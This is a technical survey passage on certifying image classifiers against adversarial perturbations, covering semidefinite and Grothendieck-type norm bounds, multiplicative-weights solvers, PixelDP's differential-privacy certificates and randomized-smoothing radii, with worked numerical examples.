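A method can still do better on many matrices. For any three signs, x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ is at least −1, so we can add the constraint X₁₂ + X₁₃ + X₂₃ ≥ −1 to the relaxation. The three vectors at 120° violate it, since their inner products sum to −1.5. Adding the constraint lowers the value for the projection from 3 to 8/3, which makes the bound exact. There are four such constraints for every three inputs, or about 320 million for a 784-pixel image, so in practice a solver could include only some of them.

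### How much an image layer gains

In an example from Awasthi and colleagues, the spectral bound is clearly too pessimistic. They wrote each colour channel of the CIFAR-10 images as a sum of cosine waves, which takes 1,024 coefficients, and projected these onto a 200-dimensional subspace chosen to be robust. The projections kept more than 99% of the signal. A projection has spectral norm 1, so the spectral bound is √1024 = 32, but the ∞→2 norms were between 19 and 21. Using them in place of 32 makes a certified radius about 1.6 times as large. Further gains would be limited, since no projection of rank 200 has an ∞→2 norm below its Frobenius norm, √200 ≈ 14.1.

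By duality, the ∞→2 norm of a projection is the largest 1-norm of any unit vector in its subspace. A unit vector has a small 1-norm when it is concentrated on a few coordinates, so the norm is smaller for subspaces whose unit vectors are all concentrated in this way. Here the coordinates are wave coefficients, so the guarantee is for an attacker who may change each coefficient, rather than each pixel, by a limited amount.

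For a convolution applied directly to pixels, the relaxation may improve very little on the spectral bound. With a grey image, stride 1 and circular padding, shifting the image only shifts the layer's output. So if a set of weights y is valid, every shifted copy is valid too, and so is the average of all the copies. That average gives every pixel the same weight and has the same sum as y. Equal weights are therefore optimal, and the relaxation returns the spectral bound.

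For these layers the spectral bound is also close to the exact value. Some wave attains the spectral norm σ. If that wave is constant or only alternates between two opposite values, the bound is exact. Otherwise, scaled to length 1, it has the entries √(2/n)·cos(…). Suppose the attacker moves each pixel by +1 or −1, matching the sign of the wave. The component of this sign vector along the wave is the wave's 1-norm. A cosine has an average absolute value of 2/π, so with a suitable phase the component is at least √(8n)/π ≈ 0.90√n. The output is then at least 0.90√n × σ long, so the spectral bound is at most 11% too high.

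Most of the factor √n is necessary here, because an attacker who may change every pixel a little can produce a change of Euclidean length √n and aim nearly all of it at the layer's most sensitive direction. The tighter bounds that Lecuyer and colleagues hoped for would lengthen certified radii by no more than 11% on such a layer. They could help more where the layer weights its inputs unequally. With three colour channels, the same argument allows the spectral bound to be up to √3 × 1.11 ≈ 1.92 times the true norm, for instance when the layer depends mainly on the green channel. With stride 2 on a grey image, the limit is 2.22, because some pixels may carry much more weight than their neighbours. Fully connected layers have no such symmetry, so the spectral bound can be up to √n times the true norm.

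### The ∞→1 norm

By duality, the same relaxation and certificates apply to 2-norm attacks with Laplace noise, using WWᵀ in place of WᵀW and one weight per output.

For ∞-norm attacks the ∞→1 norm is the largest value of y·(Wx) over two sign vectors, x for the inputs and y for the outputs. The relaxation therefore needs two families of unit vectors, vⱼ for the inputs and uᵢ for the outputs:

maximise the sum of all Wᵢⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ).

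This is again a semidefinite program, whose matrix contains the inner products of all m + n vectors. A certificate assigns a weight sᵢ to each output and a weight tⱼ to each input. If s₁y₁² + … + sₘyₘ² + t₁x₁² + … + tₙxₙ² is at least 2y·(Wx) for all x and y, then the ∞→1 norm is at most half the sum of all the weights.

The example matrix, for which the ∞→2 relaxation is exact, already shows a gap here. Once v₁ and v₂ are fixed, the best uᵢ points along the weighted sum of them in row i, and the value depends only on c = v₁·v₂:

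√(5 + 4c) + √(10 − 6c).

This equals 5, the true norm, at c = 1 and c = −1, where the vectors are signs. In between it is larger, with a maximum of 5.401 at c = −1/12. The output weights 2.17 and 3.25 with the input weights 3.25 and 2.17 certify an upper bound of 5.42. Simpler bounds are looser, with the sum of all absolute entries giving 7 and √2 times the ∞→2 norm giving 5.83.

The gap can be much larger than 8%. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has ∞→1 norm 2, but its relaxation gives 2√2 ≈ 2.83, which is 41% too high. By comparison, the ∞→2 relaxation is at most 25% too high.

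The relaxation of the ∞→1 norm gives a value at most K_G times the true norm, where K_G is Grothendieck's constant and is below 1.783. Grothendieck's inequality, from 1956, guarantees that a single constant works for matrices of every size.

The arcsine argument doesn't prove this. It needed a matrix M without negative eigenvalues, and W can be any matrix. Krivine found a way round the problem by changing the vectors before rounding them. Let c = ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.881. He constructed new unit vectors u′ᵢ and v′ⱼ with

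u′ᵢ·v′ⱼ = sin(c·(uᵢ·vⱼ)).

After random rounding, the average product of two signs is 2/π times the arcsine of this inner product, which equals (2c/π)(uᵢ·vⱼ). The average of y·(Wx) is therefore 2c/π ≈ 0.561 times the relaxation's value. Some pair of sign vectors achieves at least this average, so K_G is at most 1/0.561 ≈ 1.782.

Krivine built the new vectors from the power series of the sine, whose terms alternate in sign. He put all the minus signs into the u′ vectors and none into the v′ vectors. Each new vector lists products of the old vector's entries, scaled so that its squared length is sinh(c), which equals 1 for this choice of c. This construction requires separate vectors for inputs and outputs. The ∞→2 relaxation has only one family of vectors, but it doesn't need the construction because its M has no negative eigenvalues.

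### From one layer to a shallow network

*A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) applies both relaxations to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Its tool, GeoLIP, bounds the Lipschitz constant from the pixels to a single score. Where the score is differentiable, its gradient is a sum of the first layer's rows, each multiplied by its hidden unit's output weight if the unit is active and by 0 if it isn't. By Hölder's inequality, the score's sensitivity to ∞-norm attacks is the largest 1-norm of the gradient, and its sensitivity to 2-norm attacks is the largest 2-norm. GeoLIP maximises over all combinations of active and inactive units. Some combinations may not occur for any image, so even the exact maximum would be an upper bound on the sensitivity.

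This is nearly an ∞→1 or ∞→2 norm, except that the switches take the values 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1. Wang and colleagues write each switch as (1 + t)/2, where t is a sign, and multiply the constant term by one more sign. The answer is then half the norm of a matrix with one extra column, equal to the sum of the others, and the guarantees of K_G and √(π/2) carry over. Because the cube of sign vectors now comes from the switches rather than the attacker, even a 2-norm attack leads to a norm that is hard to compute.

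They tested GeoLIP on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits and compared it with the product of the layers' norms:

| Hidden units | Attack | Product of norms | GeoLIP | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | ∞-norm | 578.5 | 185.2 | 175.2 (exact) |
| 256 | ∞-norm | 2697 | 425.0 | 307.0 (sampled) |
| 16 | 2-norm | 13.94 | 8.801 | 8.799 (exact) |
| 256 | 2-norm | 35.72 | 18.59 | 14.61 (sampled) |

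With 16 hidden units, a computer can try all 65,536 switch settings. The relaxations are 5.7% too high for ∞-norm attacks and 0.02% too high for 2-norm attacks, far better than their worst cases. With 256 units, the relaxations are compared only with the largest gradient at 200,000 random inputs. The gap between the two may come from the relaxation, from switch settings that no image produces, or from sampling too few inputs. Their ratio stays below 1.783, which is consistent with the theory. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation, but a higher ratio would not have refuted the theory, since sampling can miss the worst input.

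The improvement over the product of norms is much larger for ∞-norm attacks (a factor of 6.3 with 256 units) than for 2-norm attacks (1.9). GeoLIP's ∞-norm bound is less than half the 1012 that the polynomial method of Latorre and colleagues gave for the same network. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had already used an equivalent program for ∞-norm attacks in 2018, as a heuristic without a guarantee. Wang and colleagues show that on these networks the standard version of LipSDP, a 2019 method for 2-norm attacks, is the dual of the ∞→2 relaxation despite its different form. The two gave identical values in every test.

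They also extended the dual program to deeper networks. For eight layers, it gave an upper bound of 8,327, compared with 82 million from the product of norms and 1,131 from sampling. They could not prove how far the bound may lie above the true constant at that depth.

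## Solving the semidefinite program for image-sized layers

The semidefinite relaxation of the ∞→2 norm has one unknown for every pair of inputs. A 32×32 grey image has 1,024 inputs, so X is a symmetric 1024×1024 matrix with 524,800 distinct entries. General-purpose solvers mostly use interior-point methods, which reach high accuracy in a few dozen steps. Each step factorises matrices as large as X, so the work per step grows roughly as the cube of the number of inputs.

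Awasthi and colleagues timed the commercial solver MOSEK on random matrices, using one core of a tablet computer. It took 67 seconds for n = 1000 and 93 minutes for n = 4500, while free software timed out above n = 800. A minute is acceptable for certifying a layer once, but too slow for training code that needs the norm after every step. A 299×299 colour image has 268,203 inputs, so if solving time grew with the cube of n, the computation would take about 37 years.

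### Multiplicative weights

Awasthi and colleagues avoid this cost by solving an easier problem many times. The relaxation has n constraints, Xⱼⱼ ≤ 1 for each input j. They replace them with a single weighted constraint,

α₁X₁₁ + … + αₙXₙₙ ≤ n,

where the weights αⱼ are positive and sum to n. Every X that satisfies the original constraints also satisfies this one, so the easier problem has at least as large a maximum. That maximum is nλ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries Mⱼₖ/√(αⱼαₖ) and M = WᵀW. This is the weighted bound from the previous section, and the algorithm searches for good weights:

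1. Start with αⱼ = 1 for every input.
2. Even out the weights slightly by setting βⱼ = (1 − δ)αⱼ + δ, where δ is the permitted relative error.
3. Compute the largest eigenvalue λ of the matrix with entries Mⱼₖ/√(βⱼβₖ), and its eigenvector u of length 1. Keep nλ if it is the smallest bound so far.
4. Set vⱼ = √n·uⱼ/√βⱼ. The products vⱼvₖ form the best X for the easier problem.
5. Multiply each αⱼ by exp(η(vⱼ² − 1)), where η is a small step size. Rescale the weights to sum to n and return to step 2.

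In step 4, vⱼ² is the value of Xⱼⱼ. If it is above 1, the solution violates the original constraint for input j, so step 5 raises that input's weight, which penalizes a large Xⱼⱼ more heavily in the next round. Step 2 limits the size of any violation. Every βⱼ is at least δ and the sum of all βⱼvⱼ² is n, so no vⱼ² can exceed n/δ.

For the example matrix, M has rows (10, −1) and (−1, 5). With η = 0.15 and without the evening-out in step 2, the first four rounds are:

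| Round | Weights | Bound on the squared norm | v₁² and v₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 20.39 | 1.93 and 0.07 |
| 2 | (1.138, 0.862) | 18.19 | 1.61 and 0.20 |
| 3 | (1.240, 0.760) | 17.18 | 1.28 and 0.55 |
| 4 | (1.291, 0.709) | 17.001 | 1.02 and 0.97 |

The true squared norm is 17. The best weights are (22/17, 12/17) ≈ (1.294, 0.706), which give exactly 17. Every row of the table gives a valid bound, and so do any other positive weights. For example, (1.1, 0.9) gives 18.71. An implementation can therefore stop at any time, or use a step size with no theoretical support, and still produce a safe certificate.

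The step size affects the speed. With η = 0.25, the first weight in the example goes from 1 to 1.228, then 1.326, then 1.258, moving back and forth across the best value. The convergence proof uses a step of about δ²/n, which is only 0.00001 for 1,024 inputs and δ = 0.1. Awasthi and colleagues found that larger steps work well in practice, although very large ones may make the weights oscillate.

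### What the algorithm guarantees

With the small step size, O(n log n/δ³) rounds bring the bound on the squared norm within a factor of 1 + δ of the relaxation's optimum. The proof averages the matrices X from all the rounds. A constraint can't stay violated on average, because its weight would grow exponentially, so every diagonal entry of the averaged X ends up at most about 1 + δ. The value of the averaged X equals the average of the bounds nλ, which is an upper bound on the optimum. Dividing the averaged X by 1 + δ therefore gives a matrix that satisfies the constraints and has a value within that factor of the upper bound, and the optimum lies between the two.

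For 1,024 inputs and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 7 million rounds, ignoring constant factors. Each eigenvalue computation takes time proportional to s/δ, up to logarithmic factors, where s is the number of non-zero entries of M. The total time is about ns/δ⁴, compared with n^1.5·s/δ^2.5 for the earlier method of Arora, Hazan and Kale. By these formulas, the newer method is faster only when δ is above n^(−1/3), or about 10% for 1,024 inputs.

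The measured times are more encouraging, because in practice the program stops once the bound no longer improves noticeably:

| Inputs | Multiplicative weights | MOSEK |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 5.6 s | 67 s |
| 2000 | 36 s | 621 s |
| 3000 | 143 s | 1,388 s |
| 4500 | 519 s | 5,580 s |

The bounds were within 0.5% of MOSEK's values for the squared norm, or about 0.25% for the norm itself. On a graphics processor, 200 rounds with 20,000 inputs took 30 minutes, but Awasthi and colleagues do not report how close those bounds were to the optimum.

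All these tests used random matrices with normally distributed entries, which are probably an easy case. The eigenvectors of such a matrix favour no particular input, so for large n the starting weights (1, 1, …, 1) should already be close to optimal. A trained fully connected layer may depend much more on the centre of the image than on its corners, so it could need many more rounds.

### Making the certificate safe

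Power iteration approaches the largest eigenvalue from below, so stopping it early can make the bound invalid. With the best weights for the example matrix, λ is 8.5, and an estimate of 8.4 would give an upper bound of 16.8 on the squared norm, which is less than the norm's true squared value.

Only the final weights, yⱼ = λβⱼ, need a rigorous check. If the smallest eigenvalue of diag(y) − M is −ε, adding ε to every yⱼ makes the certificate valid and raises the bound on the squared norm by nε. For matrices of moderate size, a standard routine can compute all the eigenvalues. Gram iteration can also be used for the check, because λ is the squared spectral norm of a rescaled layer, with column j of W divided by √βⱼ.

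Using power iteration on the rescaled layer also saves memory, because the search can run without storing M or X. The final check still needs an upper bound on λ, which is harder to get without storing a large matrix.

The published pseudocode pairs the smallest bound with the wrong weights. It stores the average of y over all rounds so far, and these averaged weights sum to the average of the bounds rather than the smallest. In the example, the averaged weights after four rounds give a bound of 18.19, while λβ from the fourth round gives 17.001. Both bounds are valid, but anyone checking the stored weights would find a looser bound than the one reported.

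### Convolutions need only a few weights

For a convolution, symmetry makes most of this search unnecessary. On a grey image with stride 1 and circular padding, equal weights are optimal by the averaging argument in the previous section, so the first round gives the relaxation's optimum.

Shifting a colour image moves all three channels together but doesn't mix them. Averaging a valid set of weights over all shifts therefore leaves one weight per channel, which every pixel in that channel shares. Call these weights y_R, y_G and y_B. If the image has N pixel positions, then

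∞→2 norm of the layer ≤ √(N(y_R + y_G + y_B)).

The condition on the weights also becomes simpler. The layer does not mix frequencies, and at each frequency it acts through a small matrix K of multipliers, with one column per colour. So diag(y) − M has no negative eigenvalues exactly when, at every frequency, the 3×3 matrix diag(y_R, y_G, y_B) − K*K has none, where K* is the conjugate transpose of K. For a 32×32 colour image, this leaves three unknowns and 1,024 conditions on 3×3 matrices, instead of 3,072 unknowns and one condition on a 3072×3072 matrix.

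The averaging does not worsen the bound, so the best channel weights give the relaxation's exact optimum, which is at most 25% above the true norm. The spectral bound could be up to 92% too high for the same layer.

Suppose every kernel first converts the image to grey with the usual weights 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, and the rest of the layer has spectral norm σ. Setting the three channel weights to σ² times these numbers satisfies the condition and gives the bound √N·σ. The three grey weights have Euclidean length 0.669, so the whole layer has spectral norm 0.669σ and the spectral bound is √(3N) × 0.669σ ≈ 1.16√N·σ, which is 16% higher.

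With a stride of 2, only shifts by an even number of pixels match shifts of the output, so there is less symmetry. Pixels then need separate weights depending on whether their row and column are odd or even, which makes four weights for a grey image and twelve for a colour image. The problem is still tiny, even for a 299×299 colour image with 268,203 inputs.

Zero padding breaks the symmetry at the border, where pixels contribute to fewer outputs. We can still get valid weights by treating the layer as circular on a larger image filled out with zeros and keeping only the weights of the real pixels, but lower weights near the border may give a tighter bound. For example, the kernel (2, −1) applied to three numbers gives the outputs 2x₁ − x₂, 2x₂ − x₃ and 2x₃. The circular layer on four positions gives each input a weight of 9, for a bound of √27 ≈ 5.20. The spectral norm of the zero-padded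 layer gives a bound of √3 × 2.76 ≈ 4.78. The weights (6, 9, 7) give √22 ≈ 4.69, which is the true norm, since the input (1, −1, 1) reaches it.

For a signal of n numbers, the best weights for this kernel sum to 9n − 5, while equal weights of 9 sum to 9n, so the relative advantage of the best weights shrinks as the signal gets longer. The border can still matter in small images. With a 5×5 kernel and stride 1, 208 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit image lie within two pixels of the edge. The multiplicative weights method could find the best weights for such images, starting from the circular solution.

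### A linear-time bound for the ∞→1 norm

The multiplicative-weights algorithm works on any symmetric matrix with no negative diagonal entries, so it can also bound the ∞→1 norm. The input is a matrix of size m + n, with W/2 and its transpose in the off-diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere. For the example matrix, whose true norm is 5, equal weights give a bound of 2 × 3.193 ≈ 6.39, and the best weights give the relaxation's value of 5.40.

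Jordan and Dimakis (2021), in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, give a bound that takes only one pass through the weights. They bound the maximum 1-norm over a zonotope, the set of outputs c + Wx that a layer with centre c produces when x ranges over a cube. For each output coordinate, they find the smallest and largest possible values. Between these values, they replace the absolute value with the straight line joining its endpoints, which is never below it. The sum of these lines is a linear function of x, and Hölder's inequality gives its maximum over the cube. They prove that this maximum equals the optimum of the standard linear-programming relaxation.

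If every output keeps the same sign, the line matches the absolute value and the bound is exact. With the example matrix and centre (4, 4), neither output can become negative, so the bound equals the true maximum of 13. Adding each output's separate maximum would give 15.

A plain linear layer has centre zero, which is the worst case for this method. Each output ranges from −r to r, where r is the 1-norm of its row, so the line is flat at height r. The bound is then the sum of all absolute entries of W, which is 7 for the example matrix. This bound has no constant-factor guarantee, because for an n×n Hadamard matrix the sum is n² while the true norm is at most n√n, so the bound is too large by a factor of at least √n.

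The method is more useful for following zonotopes through a whole network, as Jordan and Dimakis do. In their tests on small classifiers with hidden layers of 100 units, it gave the tightest proven bounds for shallow networks. LipSDP gave tighter bounds for networks with nine or more hidden layers, but took about a thousand times as long.

### Higher levels of the sum-of-squares hierarchy

The semidefinite relaxation treats products of two inputs as unknowns. It is the first level of the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly tight semidefinite programs. The second level adds products of three and four inputs, and so takes account of facts that the first level misses. For any three signs,

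(1 + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)² = 4(1 + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃),

because every squared sign is 1. The left side can't be negative, so the second level automatically enforces x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ ≥ −1 for every three inputs, the constraint that made the bound exact for the three-input projection.

The difficulty is the size of the matrix, which has a row for every product of up to two inputs, or about 308,000 rows for 784 inputs. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, consider the second level impossible to run in practice for networks with about 1,000 inputs. They use a partial version that includes the higher products only within small groups of variables.

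The relaxation was tested on a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, where it bounded the sensitivity of one label's score to ∞-norm attacks. The first level gave a bound of 17.85 in 2,869 seconds. The partial second level reduced the bound by 18%, to 14.56, but took about four times as long, at 12,246 seconds. The largest value from random sampling was 9.69. These figures are for a whole network with one hidden layer, so the gain for the norm of a first layer alone could be quite different.

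For some norms, there are proofs of how quickly higher levels approach the true value. *An Argmax Principle for Sum-of-Squares Relaxations on the Sphere* (Jeronimo, Wu and Xu, August 2026) proves that for the 2→4 norm of an n×n projection, a level proportional to √n/ε gives the norm within a factor of 1 + ε, in time n^O(√n/ε). With n = 784 and ε = 0.1, this guarantee requires level 280 even if the constant of proportionality is 1, and the matrix at that level has more than 10²⁶⁰ rows.

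Jeronimo and colleagues extend the result to other p→q norms. Their proof requires p and q to be even with p below q, or the dual case, although the theorem in their introduction covers a wider range of exponents. The ∞→1, ∞→2 and 2→1 norms all have p above q, so the result doesn't apply to them. For the ∞→2 and 2→1 norms, no fixed level can guarantee a factor below √(π/2) on every matrix unless P = NP, because each fixed level takes only polynomial time.

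## From sensitivity to noise to a certificate

PixelDP uses a bound on Δ(p,q) to set the amount of noise, and a definition from differential privacy to work out what that noise guarantees. The image plays the part of the database, and its pixels are the records. Let A be a computation that involves randomness. A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for changes of size L if, for any two images x and x′ at most L apart in the p-norm and any set S of possible outputs,

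P(A(x) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(x′) is in S) + δ.

The inequality also holds with the two images swapped, so it limits changes in both directions. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, an outcome that has probability 0.9 on the original image has probability at least (0.9 − 0.05)/e ≈ 0.31 on the attacked one. An outcome with probability 0.1 can rise to at most 0.1e + 0.05 ≈ 0.32.

A PixelDP network computes h(g(x) + Z), where g is the layer before the noise, Z is the noise and h is the rest of the network. The noise makes g(x) + Z differentially private. By the post-processing property, h(g(x) + Z) satisfies the same inequality for any h, regardless of its depth, activations or training. This is because the final output lies in a set S exactly when g(x) + Z lies in the set of values that h maps into S, and the inequality already holds for that set.

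The argument fails if h receives any part of the image without noise. Suppose a skip connection carries one pixel past the noise to a later layer. The probability that this pixel arrives with a value above 0.5 is 0 when its value in the image is 0.50 and 1 when it is 0.51, so no ε satisfies the bound unless δ is 1. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore rule out skip connections from before the noise to after it.

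### From average scores to a certificate

PixelDP predicts the label with the highest average score, where the average is over the noise. Let A(x) now be the score of one label, a random number between 0 and 1, and write E A(x) for its average. If the network is (ε, δ)-differentially private for changes of size L, then for every x′ within L of x,

E A(x) ≤ e^ε × E A(x′) + δ.

We can prove this by writing the average as an integral. Since A(x) is a random number between 0 and 1, E A(x) is the integral of P(A(x) > t) over t from 0 to 1. For each t, differential privacy gives P(A(x) > t) ≤ e^ε × P(A(x′) > t) + δ. Integrating both sides over t gives the result.

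The scores must not be negative. A network that always outputs −1 is perfectly private, but −1 is larger than −e^ε, so the inequality fails with δ = 0. Lecuyer and colleagues overlooked this in an early version of the PixelDP paper and later added a correction for negative outputs. The error didn't affect their classifiers, whose scores lie between 0 and 1.

Now let a be the average score of the top label and b the highest average among the other labels. After an attack of size at most L, the top label's average is at least (a − δ)/e^ε, and every other average is at most e^ε·b + δ. The prediction holds if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, which rearranges to

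a > e^(2ε) × b + (1 + e^ε)δ.

This is PixelDP's certification condition. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, it becomes a > 7.39b + 0.186. With two labels, b = 1 − a, so the top score a must exceed 0.903. With ten labels and the other nine scores equal, a must exceed 0.553.

### How much noise

Laplace noise of scale s has a density proportional to exp(−|z|/s) in each output. If an attack moves the layer's output by v, the density at any point changes by a factor of at most exp((1-norm of v)/s). An attack of size L moves the output by at most Δ(p,1)·L in the 1-norm, so the scale s = Δ(p,1)·L/ε keeps the factor below e^ε and gives differential privacy with δ = 0. The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times its scale, hence

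σ = √2 × Δ(p,1) × L/ε.

Lecuyer and colleagues omit the √2 from the Laplace formula when they later solve for the largest attack that a given noise level protects against. Putting a standard deviation into that version gives a radius 41% too large. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) restates the mechanism with scale Δ/ε, which agrees with the formula above.

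For Gaussian noise the density ratio has no upper limit, because it keeps growing in the direction of the shift. The ratio is very large only for rare outcomes, and δ covers those. The classical calibration is

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × Δ(p,2) × L/ε, for ε at most 1.

For L = 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this gives σ ≈ 0.254Δ, and the Laplace formula gives σ ≈ 0.141Δ. For the example matrix, the required noise is:

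| Attack | Noise | Sensitivity used | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | Laplace | 1→1 norm, 4 | 0.57 |
| 1-norm | Gaussian | 1→2 norm, 3.162 | 0.80 |
| 2-norm | Gaussian | spectral norm, 3.193 | 0.81 |
| ∞-norm | Gaussian | exact ∞→2 norm, 4.123 | 1.05 |
| ∞-norm | Gaussian | largest-row bound, 5.657 | 1.44 |

The last two rows defend against the same attack, but the largest-row bound requires 37% more noise, which passes into the rest of the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a less sensitive first layer needs less noise, which does less damage to accuracy.

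A loose bound is just as harmful when the noise is already fixed, because it shrinks the certified radius. Both calibrations contain the sensitivity and L only as the product Δ·L, so for the same σ, ε and δ, a bound that is c times too large gives a radius c times too small. With σ = 1.05 on the example matrix and a top score just above 0.903, the exact norm gives a certified ∞-norm radius of 0.1, the spectral bound of 4.515 gives 0.091, and the largest-row bound gives 0.073.

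The restriction to ε ≤ 1 also matters. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, prove that for large ε the noise must be at least Δ/√(2ε) (taking L = 1), which shrinks more slowly than the 1/ε of the classical formula. The formula must therefore fail at some point. They also give an exact test. With L = 1, Gaussian noise is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if

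Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε × Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is at most t. By this test, the classical formula adds too little noise at δ = 0.05 once ε exceeds about 6.1. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) lists papers from 2014 to 2018 that misused the classical formula.

Below the limit, the classical formula adds more noise than necessary. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, it gives σ ≈ 2.54Δ, while the exact test shows that σ ≈ 1.33Δ is enough.

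The restriction also caps the radius that PixelDP can certify. Even if the top label always scores 1, the certification condition requires δ to be below 1/(1 + e^ε), or 0.27 at ε = 1. The largest certifiable radius is then 0.57σ/Δ, which is 0.145 for a network built with L = 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. This fits Lecuyer and colleagues' finding that, for 2-norm attacks on CIFAR-10, the network built for L = 0.1 fell behind the one built for L = 0.3 at radii above 0.14.

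### A tighter radius for Gaussian noise

When there are only two labels, PixelDP's certification condition doesn't use the fact that their average scores sum to 1. At the threshold of 0.903, the condition guarantees only that the top score under attack is at least 0.314 and the runner-up's is at most 0.314, which leaves a tie possible. Since the scores sum to 1, a runner-up score of at most 0.314 means the top score is at least 0.686.

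Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that Gaussian noise can guarantee. They add the noise to the image, but the proof works the same way for a layer's output u = Wx. Suppose that each noisy run of the network votes for one label, and that the top label gets a share a of the votes. An attack moves u to u + v. Nothing is known about the rest of the network except a, so we have to find the worst network that fits:

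1. The network votes for the top label when the noisy output falls in some region. This region has probability a under the noise centred at u.
2. The attack multiplies the density at a point y by exp(v·(y − u)/σ² − |v|²/(2σ²)), where |v| is the Euclidean length of v. This factor increases in the direction of v.
3. The worst region therefore consists of the points with the smallest factors, which form a half-space on the side away from v. Any other region of the same original probability swaps some of these points for points with larger factors, so it keeps more probability after the attack. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing.
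4. The half-space has probability a if its boundary lies σ·Φ⁻¹(a) from u in the direction of v. After the attack, the boundary is closer to the centre by |v|, and the probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − |v|/σ).
5. By the same argument, another label with share b can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) + |v|/σ).

The top label stays ahead as long as |v| is below σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)). An input change of p-norm r gives |v| ≤ Δ(p,2)·r, so the certified radius is

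σ/(2Δ(p,2)) × (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)).

With two labels, this radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(a)/Δ(p,2). If Δ is the exact norm, no larger radius is possible from a and b alone, because the network could be the half-space classifier. A later result that Cohen and colleagues cite shows that the same formula holds for any scores between 0 and 1, so it also applies to PixelDP, which averages scores instead of counting votes.

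With Δ = 1, σ = 0.254 and a top score of 0.903, the radius is 0.254 × 1.30 ≈ 0.33. PixelDP certifies 0.1 from the same noise and score, and re-optimising ε and δ for this prediction raises that by less than 1%. An intermediate result, *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018), uses Rényi divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ. Its radius is also too small, though much less so:

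| Method | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| PixelDP | 0.10 |
| PixelDP with the exact noise test, same ε and δ | 0.19 |
| Rényi divergence | 0.27 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.33 |

For a linear classifier, the new radius is exact. The earlier classifier that answers "yes" when x₁ + 2x₂ is positive has a 2-norm radius of 0.67 at the input (0.5, 0.5). With noise of σ = 0.517 on the input, it answers "yes" 90.3% of the time, and the new formula gives a radius of 0.517 × 1.30 ≈ 0.67, compared with 0.20 for PixelDP.

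The inequality from differential privacy gives the best possible radius if we choose the right ε, calculate δ exactly and bound only the runner-up. At the new radius of 0.33, the exact noise test with ε = 0.843 gives δ = 0.275, so the runner-up's score after the attack is at most e^0.843 × 0.097 + 0.275 = 0.5. Differential privacy therefore does not cause the loss, even though Cohen and colleagues dropped it from their analysis.

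Later work generalizes this with f-differential privacy, which replaces the single pair (ε, δ) with a curve of trade-offs. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) presents certification in both forms. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses the privacy form to certify defences that add noise in several steps, where each step can depend on the noisy results of earlier ones. Two steps with σ = 0.36 each give the same radius as one step with σ = 0.254, because the values of 1/σ² add.

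### Laplace or Gaussian noise

Lecuyer and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise against 1-norm attacks on CIFAR-10, with the noise after the first convolution and the relevant norm (1→1 for Laplace, 1→2 for Gaussian) fixed at 1:

| Network built for L = 0.1 | Laplace | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 90.5% | 88.9% |
| Largest certified 1-norm radius | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.19 | 73% | 65.4% |

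At L = 0.3 the order reversed, and the Gaussian network's certified accuracy was consistently 1.5 percentage points higher. The calibrations don't explain the reversal, because both noise levels grow in proportion to L.

The Gaussian radius of 0.19 is also hard to reconcile with the stated settings. With Δ(1,2) = 1 and σ = 0.254, PixelDP can certify a radius of at most 0.145, so a radius of 0.19 requires more noise, a lower sensitivity or an ε above 1.

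Better bounds could change the ranking. With Laplace noise of scale s, an attack of size r multiplies the runner-up's score by at most exp(Δ(1,1)·r/s). With two labels, the prediction holds as long as the result is below one half, which gives the radius

−(s/Δ(1,1)) × ln(2(1 − a)).

*Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives this radius for noise on the input and attributes it to earlier work. For ε = 1 and L = 0.1, PixelDP needs a top score of 0.881 to certify a radius of 0.1, while the new formula certifies 0.143 from the same score. The radius grows by a factor of 1.43, compared with 3.3 for Gaussian noise at its own threshold. Lecuyer and colleagues' comparison is therefore weak evidence of which noise is better with current certificates.

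In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), the tighter Laplace bound raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.7% to 60.4% at a 1-norm radius of 0.5, and from 33.2% to 38.8% at radius 1. At radius 2, it gives 16.3%, slightly below the older bound's 17.0%. A tighter bound can't give lower certified accuracy on the same network with the same noise and samples, so something other than the bound must account for some of these differences.

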